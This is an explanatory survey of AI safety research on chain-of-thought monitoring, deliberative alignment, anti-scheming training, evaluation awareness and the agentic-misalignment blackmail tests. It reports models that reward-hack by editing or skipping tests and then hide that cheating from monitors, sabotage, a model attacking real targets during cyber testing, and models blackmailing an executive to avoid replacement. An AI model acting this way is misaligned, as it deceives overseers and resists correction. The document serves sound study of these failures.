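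The gains were narrow in other ways too. Qwen3-235B's monitoring score rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. Hase and Potts also tried more general changes to the question, such as asking about a different substance or swapping "most" and "least". For these changes, the simulator's accuracy improved by only about 2 points, and on two of the datasets the gain came from more predictable answers, not better reasoning. Training on cues did not carry over to the general changes, nor did training on the general changes carry over to cues.

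Zaman and Srivastava warn that such training could teach models to mention the toy cues researchers plant but not the influences that matter in real use. Even a perfect score would show only that the reasoning predicts what the model does when the question changes, not which computation produced the answers.

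## Penalising bad reasoning: cheating that continues unannounced

A developer who finds a plan to cheat in a model's chain of thought may want to train the model not to make such plans. In reinforcement learning, the developer can do this simply by having a second model read the reasoning and lowering the reward for any reply it flags. The usual target is reward hacking, earning a high reward in a way the developer didn't intend, as the hypothetical coding model does when it looks up expected test results. Such penalties have reduced cheating in some experiments, but they have also produced models that cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning.

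### What the written reasoning gave away

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI describe training a reasoning model related to o1 and o3-mini to change a code repository so that all the unit tests passed. The model found two cheats that worked in nearly every training environment. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an exception that made the testing software skip the tests.

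The researchers prompted GPT-4o, a weaker model, to look for cheating. One version of this monitor saw only the stronger model's actions and final outputs, while the other also saw its chain of thought. The researchers used a simple text search for the two cheats to determine whether the model had actually cheated.

| What the monitor saw | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both cheats together | Precision |
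|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Precision is the share of flagged runs that contained one of the two cheats. The measured figure probably understates the precision of both monitors, because they were checking for any kind of cheating and the text search covered only two. The monitor with access to the reasoning also detected rarer cheats. In one, the model's program read the test files as it ran and extracted the expected values, much as the hypothetical coding model does.

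The model wrote about its cheating far more openly than the models in Anthropic's experiment did. This may be because its cheats were harder, since getting round the tests in an unfamiliar repository takes several steps.

After noticing each of the two widespread cheats, the OpenAI team fixed the flaw that made it possible, and the rate of cheating dropped sharply. These fixes changed what the model could gain by cheating without putting direct pressure on its reasoning.

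### Adding the monitor to the reward

For the next experiment, Baker and colleagues used a less advanced model that could edit the tests and the testing software, though the prompt told it not to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one after they undid the model's changes to the tests. That measure misses other cheats, such as writing the expected results into the program. GPT-4o was again the monitor, but now saw only the chain of thought.

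With an ordinary reward for passing the tests, the model cheated more as training went on and wrote openly about it. By the middle of training, the monitor caught almost all of the cheating.

The researchers then trained a model that earned the reward only if its code passed the tests and the monitor did not flag its reasoning. Early in training, this model produced more genuine solutions than the first one and cheated no more often. With further training, it still produced more genuine solutions and cheated less than the first model. But it continued to cheat at a substantial rate, and the share the monitor caught fell to nearly zero.

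OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) shows the difference with two examples. The model without the penalty wrote that it would define a function to skip all the tests, and did so. The model with the penalty wrote at length about why a counter might be increasing at the wrong time and ended with a choice between fixing the code and adapting the test. It then replaced the test's only check with an instruction that does nothing.

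A monitor that also had access to the model's actions could easily have caught that edit, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could hide such a cheat from all oversight. Baker and colleagues expect more complicated cheats to be harder to carry out without written planning, at least for now.

They also used the monitor as a filter, giving each model up to 32 attempts to produce a solution the monitor accepted. Halfway through training, the model without the penalty often used up all its attempts because it kept announcing its cheats. The model with the penalty always produced one the monitor accepted, but from about a quarter of the way through training, the share of its accepted solutions that were cheats rose quickly. The other model's share stayed low, so the monitor was more reliable when the model had not trained against it.

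### Why training removes the sign first

The penalty applies only when the model's written reasoning reveals the cheating. In an invented example, honest attempts pass the tests 30% of the time and altering the tests always produces a pass. A pass earns a reward of 1, or 0 if the monitor flags the reasoning. Honest work then earns 0.3 on average, cheating with a written plan earns 0, and cheating without writing the plan down earns 1.

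Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the replies a model produces. If all of its early cheats include a written plan to cheat, the penalty leaves honest replies with the highest reward, and training pushes the model towards honesty. Once the model happens to cheat without writing the plan, that reply gets the full reward and becomes more common. This would explain why Baker and colleagues saw a benefit early on and concealment later. Leaving out a few sentences is also a much smaller change than learning to solve harder programming problems.

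The same reasoning suggests that a penalty should reduce cheating when unwritten cheating succeeds less often than honest work, because honest work then earns more reward. The cheat might be too complicated to carry out without written planning, or the model might be good at the task. A developer could also stop training before unwritten cheating spreads, but would need a reliable measure of cheating to know when to stop. With such a measure, the developer could usually penalise the cheating itself.

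Another option is to remove the reward for cheating. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), whose work Zhou and Tao (2026) summarise in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, distinguish cases where the rewards for reasoning and outcome conflict from cases where they don't. For the coding model, they conflict when look-up code passes the tests but mentioning it lowers the reward. If hidden tests make look-up code fail, the model gains nothing by cheating silently.

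Anthropic applied a similar idea to Claude Mythos Preview, according to its April 2026 risk update. Early versions in internal use had shown worrying behaviour, so Anthropic added training environments that penalise actions such as gaining unauthorised access or destroying things to get round an obstacle. These environments don't reward completing the task, because that could favour more covert versions of the same behaviour. This is a sensible precaution, but its effect is unmeasured, as Anthropic doesn't report a comparison with environments that do reward completion.

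### One monitor score, very different rates of cheating

Zhou and Tao tested whether a low monitor score at the end of training shows that the penalty worked. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on short programming problems with one visible test, which determined the reward, and two hidden tests. Without a monitor, the model learned to write the visible test's expected result into its program.

Two of their monitors look for early commitment to an answer. A model that intends to copy the expected result could write its program almost at once, whereas one that is working out a general solution usually could not. The monitor therefore cuts the reasoning short, has the model answer immediately four times and calculates the share c of these answers that match the program it eventually wrote. One version does this at a single point, a quarter of the way through the reasoning. The other combines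 five points:

score = Σ wⱼcⱼ

where the weights wⱼ add up to 1. Training penalised replies whose score was above the average for eight replies to the same problem. A third monitor was a linear probe on the model's activations.

On recorded replies, all three monitors could tell cheating from honest work better than chance, scoring between 0.73 and 0.78 on the scale where 0.5 is guessing. Zhou and Tao then ran the training three times with each monitor, changing only the random seed. These are the shares of replies at the end that passed the visible test but failed a hidden one:

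| Monitor in the reward | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early commitment, five points | 15.6% | 93.8% | 88.3% |
| Early commitment, one point | 93.0% | 13.3% | 9.4% |
| Activation probe | 95.3% | 96.9% | 96.1% |

In a single run without a monitor, the cheating rate was 98.4%. The median early-commitment score was zero in all six runs that trained against it, so a developer who looked only at that score could not have told the runs with 9% cheating from those with 94%. In one of the worst runs, every reply began with nearly the same sentence about carefully reading the tests, which pushed the copied answer past the points where the monitor checked for it.

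The probe failed because its score was practically zero from the first recorded training step, which gave the model almost no incentive to change. The researchers had validated it on activations at the end of the program, but during training they applied it after an added question about whether the model had answered truthfully.

The early-commitment score was easy to lower, because the penalty compared each reply only with others to the same problem and so always favoured later commitment. Three runs per monitor are also too few to estimate how often the penalty helps. But the hidden tests are some evidence that the better runs produced real solutions. In those runs, 70% to 79% of the programs that passed the visible test also passed the hidden ones, compared with at most 3.4% in the runs dominated by cheating.

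### Training against a deception probe

One reason to penalise activations rather than text is that a model can't simply leave a sentence out of them. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), at the research nonprofit FAR.AI, tested this approach in *The Obfuscation Atlas*. Their coding environment, which Zhou and Tao later adapted, lets a model earn reward by writing expected test results into its code. They added a penalty based on a probe trained to detect deception and found three kinds of outcome.

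| Outcome | What the model does | What favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Doesn't resort to deceptive solutions | A strong probe penalty together with strong KL regularisation |
| Obfuscated policy | Cheats and writes text that doesn't trigger the probe, typically by justifying the cheat | The probe penalty, when the conditions for honesty are not met |
| Obfuscated activations | Cheats while its activations change so that the probe no longer detects the deception | Drift in the activations during reinforcement learning, with or without a penalty |

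KL regularisation subtracts a penalty from the reward, proportional to the KL divergence between the model being trained and a reference copy, usually the model before this training. With a large coefficient, the model loses a lot of reward if it moves far from its earlier behaviour.

Taufeeque and colleagues show theoretically why the penalty itself should encourage only the obfuscated policy. In its simplest form, a policy-gradient method, the standard kind of reinforcement learning for language models, changes the weights in the direction

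R(y) · ∇ log π(y)

where y is a reply, π(y) is the model's probability of producing it, and R(y) is its reward, including any penalty. The update treats R(y) as a fixed number. It makes replies with a high reward more likely but doesn't calculate how a change in the activations would alter the probe's score. The model therefore learns to write different text, and any change in activations that fools the probe is a side effect.

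The honest outcomes suggest that training on a monitor doesn't always produce concealment. Strong KL regularisation probably helps by keeping the activations close to those on which the probe works. It could also limit cheating directly by keeping the model close to its starting point, where it rarely cheated. A developer would have to test regularisation without the probe to know how much the probe contributes to the honesty.

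Regularisation can also have the opposite effect on what a model writes. In follow-up experiments to their work on open models at the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha and colleagues compared two runs in which models learned to cheat despite instructions not to. The model trained with a KL penalty wrote reasoning that didn't match what it did, while the model trained without one reasoned openly. One possible explanation is that the original model would rarely write about cheating, so a penalty for departing from it discourages such passages but does little to discourage the cheating itself. The comparison is preliminary, and it doesn't contradict the FAR.AI result, which also required a strong penalty on deception.

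### Penalties on the output that change the reasoning

Penalising only a model's final output can also change its chain of thought. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (2025), lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on simple puzzles and penalised only its final output. In one puzzle, the model had to work out which objects would activate a detector, and each use of the word "detector" in its output reduced its reward, up to a limit. The word also became less common in the chain of thought, and in some runs it disappeared from it.

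In a second puzzle, the model had to submit the size of the largest island in a grid to a checking program. The researchers had added a random number to the correct answer, so the model could succeed only by cheating, either by reading the program or by altering it. When they penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the output, the phrase almost vanished from the reasoning too, but the model still read the answer from a variable with that name and succeeded as often as before.

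The effect also occurred when the penalty covered more than a single phrase. When another model penalised any explanation that mentioned reading the checking program, such mentions became rarer in the reasoning too. In some replies, the model being trained wrote that it could not see the program's code while issuing a command to read it.

The researchers call this feedback spillover and suggest two causes. The same weights produce the reasoning and the output, so training that changes one may change the other. The output also depends on the reasoning before it, so if innocent-looking reasoning tends to lead to innocent-looking output, training will reward both. Using separate models for the reasoning and the output reduced the first effect in some runs, but the results varied a lot.

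Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out in a comment that the experiment made concealment easy because the cheat needed little or no reasoning, there was only one task, and the model could not succeed honestly. The broader penalty also lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points, which could mean that concealment hurts performance or that the penalty prevented some cheating. In reply, lukemarks said that a run four times as long had ended with a higher success rate and even fewer mentions of the cheat in the reasoning.

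Zhou and Tao report that Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that models penalised only for their outputs learned to obscure their reasoning, even on tasks outside their training. A developer who checks the chain of thought only on the tasks used for a fix would therefore not know whether the fix had also changed it on other tasks.

Almost every safety fix puts pressure on outputs, so strong spillover into written reasoning would make that reasoning much less useful as evidence of repair. Guan and colleagues found little loss of monitorability in large training runs, which suggests that spillover is not always strong. Those runs also graded outputs, though they may not have penalised mentions of cheating as directly as the puzzle experiments did.

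### Accidental grading in 2026

After their 2025 experiments, OpenAI's researchers advised developers not to put strong pressure on the reasoning of advanced models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that OpenAI put no direct pressure on the reasoning of those two open models, partly so that others could monitor it. The advice proved difficult to follow, even after it was adopted.

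In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. These episodes involved office work, operating computers through a graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

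Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed the model's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. In one test, a model has to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Among runs with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview is also more capable in general, so this rise can't be attributed to the error. Anthropic assumes only that long sequential tasks are hard to do without leaving a trace in the written reasoning, not that the written reasoning is complete.

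The nonprofit Redwood Research argues in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that Anthropic should have caught the problem earlier. A separate error had already exposed less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples, and Opus 4's reasoning had been exposed because Anthropic had not decided whether avoiding this was a priority. Redwood suggests that someone could have inspected 100 random inputs to the reward calculation. If 8% of episodes were affected and the examples were independent, this inspection would have a 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%, chance of missing the error. It would miss an error affecting 0.01% of episodes about 99% of the time. Redwood also proposes an automated test that changes only the chain of thought and checks whether the reward changes.

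OpenAI built a system to detect accidental grading of the chain of thought and used it to scan its earlier training runs. It found that graders had seen the chain of thought during some of the training of several recent OpenAI models. In the affected training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader involved had scored 1.5% of the runs. OpenAI shared a draft with Redwood staff, and Redwood reviewed the findings in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

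OpenAI concluded that this was unlikely to have done substantial damage. Seeing the chain of thought had made no measurable difference to the graders' scores, and the monitorability score from Guan and colleagues' work had stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the monitorability score unaffected. In separate experiments, it deliberately put pressure on models' reasoning, and this did not cause the changes it was looking for. All but one of these experiments used more samples than the accidents had affected.

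Redwood largely agrees. It estimates that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing these models. It remains concerned that effects too small for OpenAI's measurements to detect could still matter, because the training runs are so large.

In Redwood's example, a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected runs, and the grader gives those runs a lower score. Since 1.5% of all runs were affected, that would be 15 runs in a million (Redwood's own figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error). The model might learn not to mention the desire, but its monitorability score would stay the same because the rest of its reasoning had not changed. Redwood estimates a probability of about 3% that the accident suppressed mentions of such goals or of other worrying things.

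Even then, Redwood expects the reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful, but developers would lose early evidence that the model had bad goals. The example is concealment on a very small scale, and OpenAI's experiments do not rule it out because they mostly examined other properties of the reasoning. The favourable conclusion also depends partly on statements by OpenAI for which the public evidence is incomplete. Redwood thinks spillover and training on the outputs of earlier models may well affect monitorability more than these accidents did.

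### Making the reasoning informative again

Written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring even if developers stop accidentally grading it. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers report that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make advanced models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

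Some of the damage may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output, measured by the mutual information between the two. This stage uses no monitor, so the model can't earn the reward by learning what a particular monitor overlooks. It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less informative, including one that had been trained against a monitor.

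For the coding model, such training might bring the plan to look up answers back into the chain of thought. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model cheats, so the developer would still have to remove the cheating, preferably by changing the tests so that cheating no longer works.

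## Training models to reason about safety rules

Penalising bad reasoning discourages a model from writing certain things, but doesn't give it examples of what to write instead. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced for its o-series reasoning models in December 2024, provides them. It trains a model to recall the developer's safety rules in its chain of thought, apply them to the request and then answer. This makes it the most direct attempt so far to train the process behind a safe answer, although the training data are still text.

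### From written rules to trained reasoning

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes these steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the safety rules that apply to each request in the system prompt, and have the model write its reasoning and a reply.
3. Use a reward model that can see the rules to filter out poor examples.
4. Delete the rules from the remaining examples, and fine-tune the model on the reasoning and the reply.
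5. Continue with reinforcement learning, again using a reward model that can see the rules.

Let q be the request, s the rules, c the reasoning and r the reply. The examples come from the distribution P(c, r | q, s), and fine-tuning then raises

P(c, r | q) = P(c | q) · P(r | q, c)

The second expression omits the rules s, so the model has to learn their content to reproduce the reasoning. In RLHF, by contrast, the rules only guide the scoring of replies, so the model has to infer them from the scores.

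In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks in a simple letter-substitution code how an adult website can take payments that the police can't trace. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the message, notes that the user is trying to trick it, and finds the policy on helping people break the law. It then refuses.

Baker and colleagues' model could avoid its penalty by not writing down its plan to cheat. In step 4, the model can't lower its loss by leaving out reasoning, because the loss is low only if it gives a high probability to the whole argument. But the reinforcement learning in step 5 could bring the problem back if the reward model scored the chain of thought as well as the reply.

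The training also doesn't guarantee that the reply depends on the reasoning. A model can predict a refusal from a request for bomb-making instructions alone, so it could learn the argument and the refusal separately. Ma and colleagues' model seemed to do something similar, since its refusals depended more on a label than on the assessment before it. But Nguyen and colleagues compared how models compute refusals and found that reasoning in the training data can change more than the text a model writes.

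In OpenAI's tests, o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and also refused fewer harmless requests. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the method works well against jailbreaks but objects that it teaches a model the rules without teaching it to follow them as their writers intended. On this view, a model with bad goals would only get better at reasoning about the rules.

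### Students that keep some of their old behaviour

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested what remains in models after such training. They showed the safety rules to seven teacher models, which were reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and had each write safety reasoning. They then filtered this reasoning and trained six smaller student models on it. The students had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and came from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families.

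The students learned to reason about safety, and the training made them safer. When another model attacked them by repeatedly rewording a harmful request, the attack's success rate fell from 68% to 18% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and from 88% to 68% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama. But when the researchers sampled eight replies to each harmful request, many requests produced both safe and unsafe replies, so whether the old behaviour appeared depended partly on chance. For many of the requests where a single reply had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe.

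To trace the unsafe replies, Pathmanathan and Huang compared each student with a copy saved before the safety training. They ran both versions on the same request and reply, and took the activation at the last token of the reply from each. Their similarity measure is

similarity = (h_after · h_before) / (‖h_after‖ ‖h_before‖)

where h_after and h_before are the two activations at the same layer, so this is their cosine similarity. Unsafe replies tended to score higher than safe ones. The researchers therefore selected the reply with the lowest similarity from each group of eight.

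These are the average reductions compared with taking a single reply. They are relative, so a 28.2% reduction would lower an attack success rate of 40% to about 29%. A negative number is an increase.

| Selection from eight replies | DAN attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | StrongREJECT attacks | Mathematics score (GSM8K) | Knowledge score (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −1.5% | 0.3% | −2.6% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
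| Largest KL divergence from the earlier copy | 19.1% | 17.0% | 31.9% | 29.8% | 36.4% |
| Lowest similarity at layer 12 | 28.2% | 31.3% | 35.4% | 7.6% | 11.4% |
| Lowest similarity at layer 12, after reinforcement learning | 21.9% | 35.3% | 48.0% | 5.3% | 9.7% |

Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe replies come from the "base model", their term for the student before safety training. The term is misleading because these students had already been through ordinary post-training. They retained the behaviour of a finished chat model, not necessarily anything from pretraining.

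The measurements fit this conclusion but don't establish it. By the last token, both versions have processed the entire reply, so the activation can reflect whether that reply was a refusal. The training consisted largely of refusals with a new style of reasoning, so it plausibly changed the activations on such replies most. If so, choosing the least similar reply may just select refusals. The mathematics and knowledge tests would not show whether the method also favours refusals of harmless requests. Showing that the old process causes the unsafe replies would require intervening on the activations.

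In a useful control, Pathmanathan and Huang applied the same selection to models that had been through ordinary instruction tuning, comparing each with its version before that tuning. Attack success changed by less than 3% on all three benchmarks. They infer that the problem is a by-product of teaching models to reason. Alternatively, instruction tuning may change so much about a model that similarity to the earlier version is a poor indicator of safety in particular.

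### Borrowed reasoning and the model's own

The students in this experiment copied reasoning from other models, whereas OpenAI's procedure can use a model's own reasoning. A small model that copies a larger one may learn its phrases without being able to make the judgements behind them. Larger teacher models did not reliably make students safer, but reasoning from the smallest teacher did the most damage to general ability, cutting the 14-billion-parameter student's scores by 48% to 57%.

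In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had models write their own safety reasoning. For harmful requests, they added an instruction stating that the request was harmful and that the model should refuse. They kept the replies that a safety classifier accepted, deleted the instruction and fine-tuned the model on the remaining requests and replies. The table gives the share of harmful replies from Qwen3-1.7B.

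| Training | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 36.1% | 51.1% |
| SafeChain, another model's replies | 47.3% | 57.5% | 43.9% |
| STAR-1, another model's reasoning about policies | 37.4% | 7.7% | 46.6% |
| ThinkSafe, the model's own reasoning | 28.7% | 9.6% | 29.2% |

ThinkSafe used the same requests as SafeChain, so the choice of requests can't explain its advantage. The instruction to refuse might explain part of it. The model still gave harmful replies to 29.2% of the WildJailbreak requests after training on its own reasoning, so borrowed reasoning is probably not the only reason old behaviour survives. These are again small models, and the result may not hold for the much larger ones that developers sell.

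Imitation also works unevenly across model families. In Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), *BEYOND SFT*, training on STAR-1 raised the average safety score of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same data raised the score of IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview by only 0.02. Granite started with a higher score, but the DeepSeek model overtook it. The researchers suspect that STAR-1 suited the DeepSeek model because the dataset's reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1.

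Jia and colleagues got better results from reinforcement learning that rewarded safety in the reasoning and the answer together. On the DeepSeek model, this training improved safety and accuracy in competition mathematics. They report that it also suppressed unsafe exploratory reasoning. But the reward covered the reasoning text directly, so the cleaner text is weak evidence about the underlying process. Baker and colleagues' low monitor scores were weak evidence for the same reason.

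### Rules against scheming

In 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research applied deliberative alignment to a harder target: scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while pursuing another goal. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) acknowledges that training against scheming may only teach the model to hide it better.

The researchers wrote a short set of principles. The first forbids strategic deception and covert actions, which they define as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. Others require the model to report violations, share its reasoning and refer unclear cases to humans. The researchers trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read these principles and reason about them before acting. As a stand-in for scheming, they counted covert actions.

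The tests covered 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different researchers had built them independently of the training tasks, using other methods and for other purposes.

| Test | Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions | o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

A thirtyfold reduction on tasks so different from the training tasks is good evidence that the models learned more than a list of forbidden replies. The improvement was smaller in a second test, which used conversations representative of real ChatGPT use. There, the training reduced deception, such as falsely claiming to have fixed code, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI cautions that the two reductions aren't directly comparable because the tests use different methods, and says it doesn't fully understand why the second was smaller.

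The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes cases where a model cited the written rules correctly in its chain of thought but took a covert action anyway, and others where it misquoted the rules to justify one. In such cases, the model had learned to discuss the rules without reliably acting on them.

In another experiment, the researchers gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical GPT-5, then trained it against scheming. The sabotage disappeared but came back under adversarial prompts, so the training had suppressed the goal without removing it. They also took a model that had been through the safety training and trained it further for performance alone. Its deceptive actions increased again, and it referred to the rules less often. This is some evidence that reasoning about the rules had been restraining the model, though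 further training can change both for other reasons.

### How test awareness distorts a comparison

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that the anti-scheming training increased it. They edited the models' chains of thought to measure its effect. Removing reasoning about being tested made covert actions more common, and adding it made them less common. Part of the measured improvement may therefore come from increased evaluation awareness.

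Suppose a model suspects a test in a share p of runs. It acts covertly at rate a in those runs and at rate u in the others. The measured rate is

m = p · a + (1 − p) · u

Suppose a model acts covertly in 1% of runs where it suspects a test and 20% of runs where it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 40% of runs, the measured rate of covert action is 12.4%. If training only makes the model suspect a test more often, in 95% of runs, the measured rate falls to about 2%. The developer would see an 84% reduction, although the model still acts covertly in a fifth of the runs where it suspects nothing.

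The formula also limits how much of the drop awareness can explain. Even if o3 never acted covertly when it suspected a test, awareness alone could reduce the rate from 13% to 0.4% only if runs in which o3 suspected nothing became about 32 times rarer. If these made up 60% of runs before the training, they would have to fall below 2%. Such a large rise in awareness seems unlikely, so the training probably changed o3's behaviour in other ways too. The calculation assumes that u is the same in every environment, which it probably isn't. A developer also needs to know u itself to predict how the model will behave in real use.

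Comparing runs where a model mentions a test with runs where it does not won't give a reliable estimate of u, because the environments that look artificial may also offer the clearest chance to cheat. Editing the chain of thought avoids this problem because the environment stays the same. But an edit removes only the written suspicion, and the model may still recognise the test. The edited text may also be something the model would rarely write on its own.

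### What the suspicion does to behaviour

Models can behave less safely in evaluations than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how OpenAI's agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the evaluations. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing.

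They then changed the prompt. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. This suggests that developers need to know what a model thinks a test is for, as well as whether it suspects it is being tested.

A small experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fits that result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task designed to tempt the model into cheating, and added a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The line told the model both that it was being tested and what the test was for, so the experiment can't separate the effects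 of the two.

Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across peralice's benchmark, compared with about 30% for the next-best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But it also exploited flaws in a task, taken from another benchmark, that was not designed as a trap. Its low average may therefore partly reflect how recognisable the traps were. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also treat that as a reason to behave worse. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access left on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

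Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its written belief in a simulation may therefore have been more an excuse for the attacks than their cause. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

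Good behaviour is harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested, which complicated the investigation of this incident. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether the reason was improved training or awareness of being evaluated. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these two explanations.

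### Fewer unsuspecting runs to compare

Testers are running out of cases in which advanced models don't suspect they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering the possibility is weaker than believing it, and we can't tell from the figure alone how the model would otherwise have behaved. But testers can look for unsuspecting behaviour in only the remaining 4% of cases, which are probably not typical.

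Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2 more narrowly measured whether the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals examined each transcript, and a judge scored the evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) recounts that 43% of transcripts reached the threshold, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. This suggests that awareness often influenced what the model did. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the influence made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the audit's results for the influence.

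Reading the chain of thought for signs that a model suspects a test may also become less reliable. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, describes a test in which models solved mathematics problems without writing out their working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best model tested before it managed problems that would take the student about six. Recent models were also better at leaving content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Recognising a test probably takes far less computation than solving a competition problem, so a model may notice that it is being tested without writing anything about it.

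## How Anthropic trained Claude not to blackmail

While trying to stop Claude from blackmailing people in tests, Anthropic trained some copies of one model on good behaviour alone and others on good behaviour together with the reasons for it. It then measured them all on the same tests.

### The blackmail test

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes the original experiments, which put 16 models from several companies into invented office situations. In the best known situation, the model plays Alex, an AI agent that handles email for a company called Summit Bridge and has instructions to serve American interests. It learns from the emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair and will replace it at 5 p.m. with a system that has different goals. Other emails suggest that colleagues have already failed to change his mind and that the people who could overrule him are out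 of reach.

Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 of 100 runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so at the same rate, and GPT-4.1 in 80% of runs. Anthropic calls this agentic misalignment, meaning that an agent deliberately chooses a harmful action nobody asked for. A threat to the model was enough to cause blackmail, even without a conflict of goals. Opus 4 still blackmailed Johnson in 86% of runs when the prompt gave it no goal and the emails said its replacement would have the same priorities. No model resorted to blackmail when there was neither a threat nor a conflict of goals.

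The researchers had repeatedly rewritten the scenario to provoke Claude models and remove harmless options, so the 96% rate does not estimate how often blackmail would happen in real use. Anthropic knew of no real cases. Still, instructing Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, and giving it two similar rules, only lowered the rate to 37%.

### Anthropic's diagnosis

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for the blackmail. Training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally encouraged it, other training might have generalised badly, or the safety training might have left a gap. They now think the gap is largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat without tools, so it taught the model little about how to behave as an agent in charge of a company's email. In their view,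 the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, treating the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acting as an AI in such a story might.

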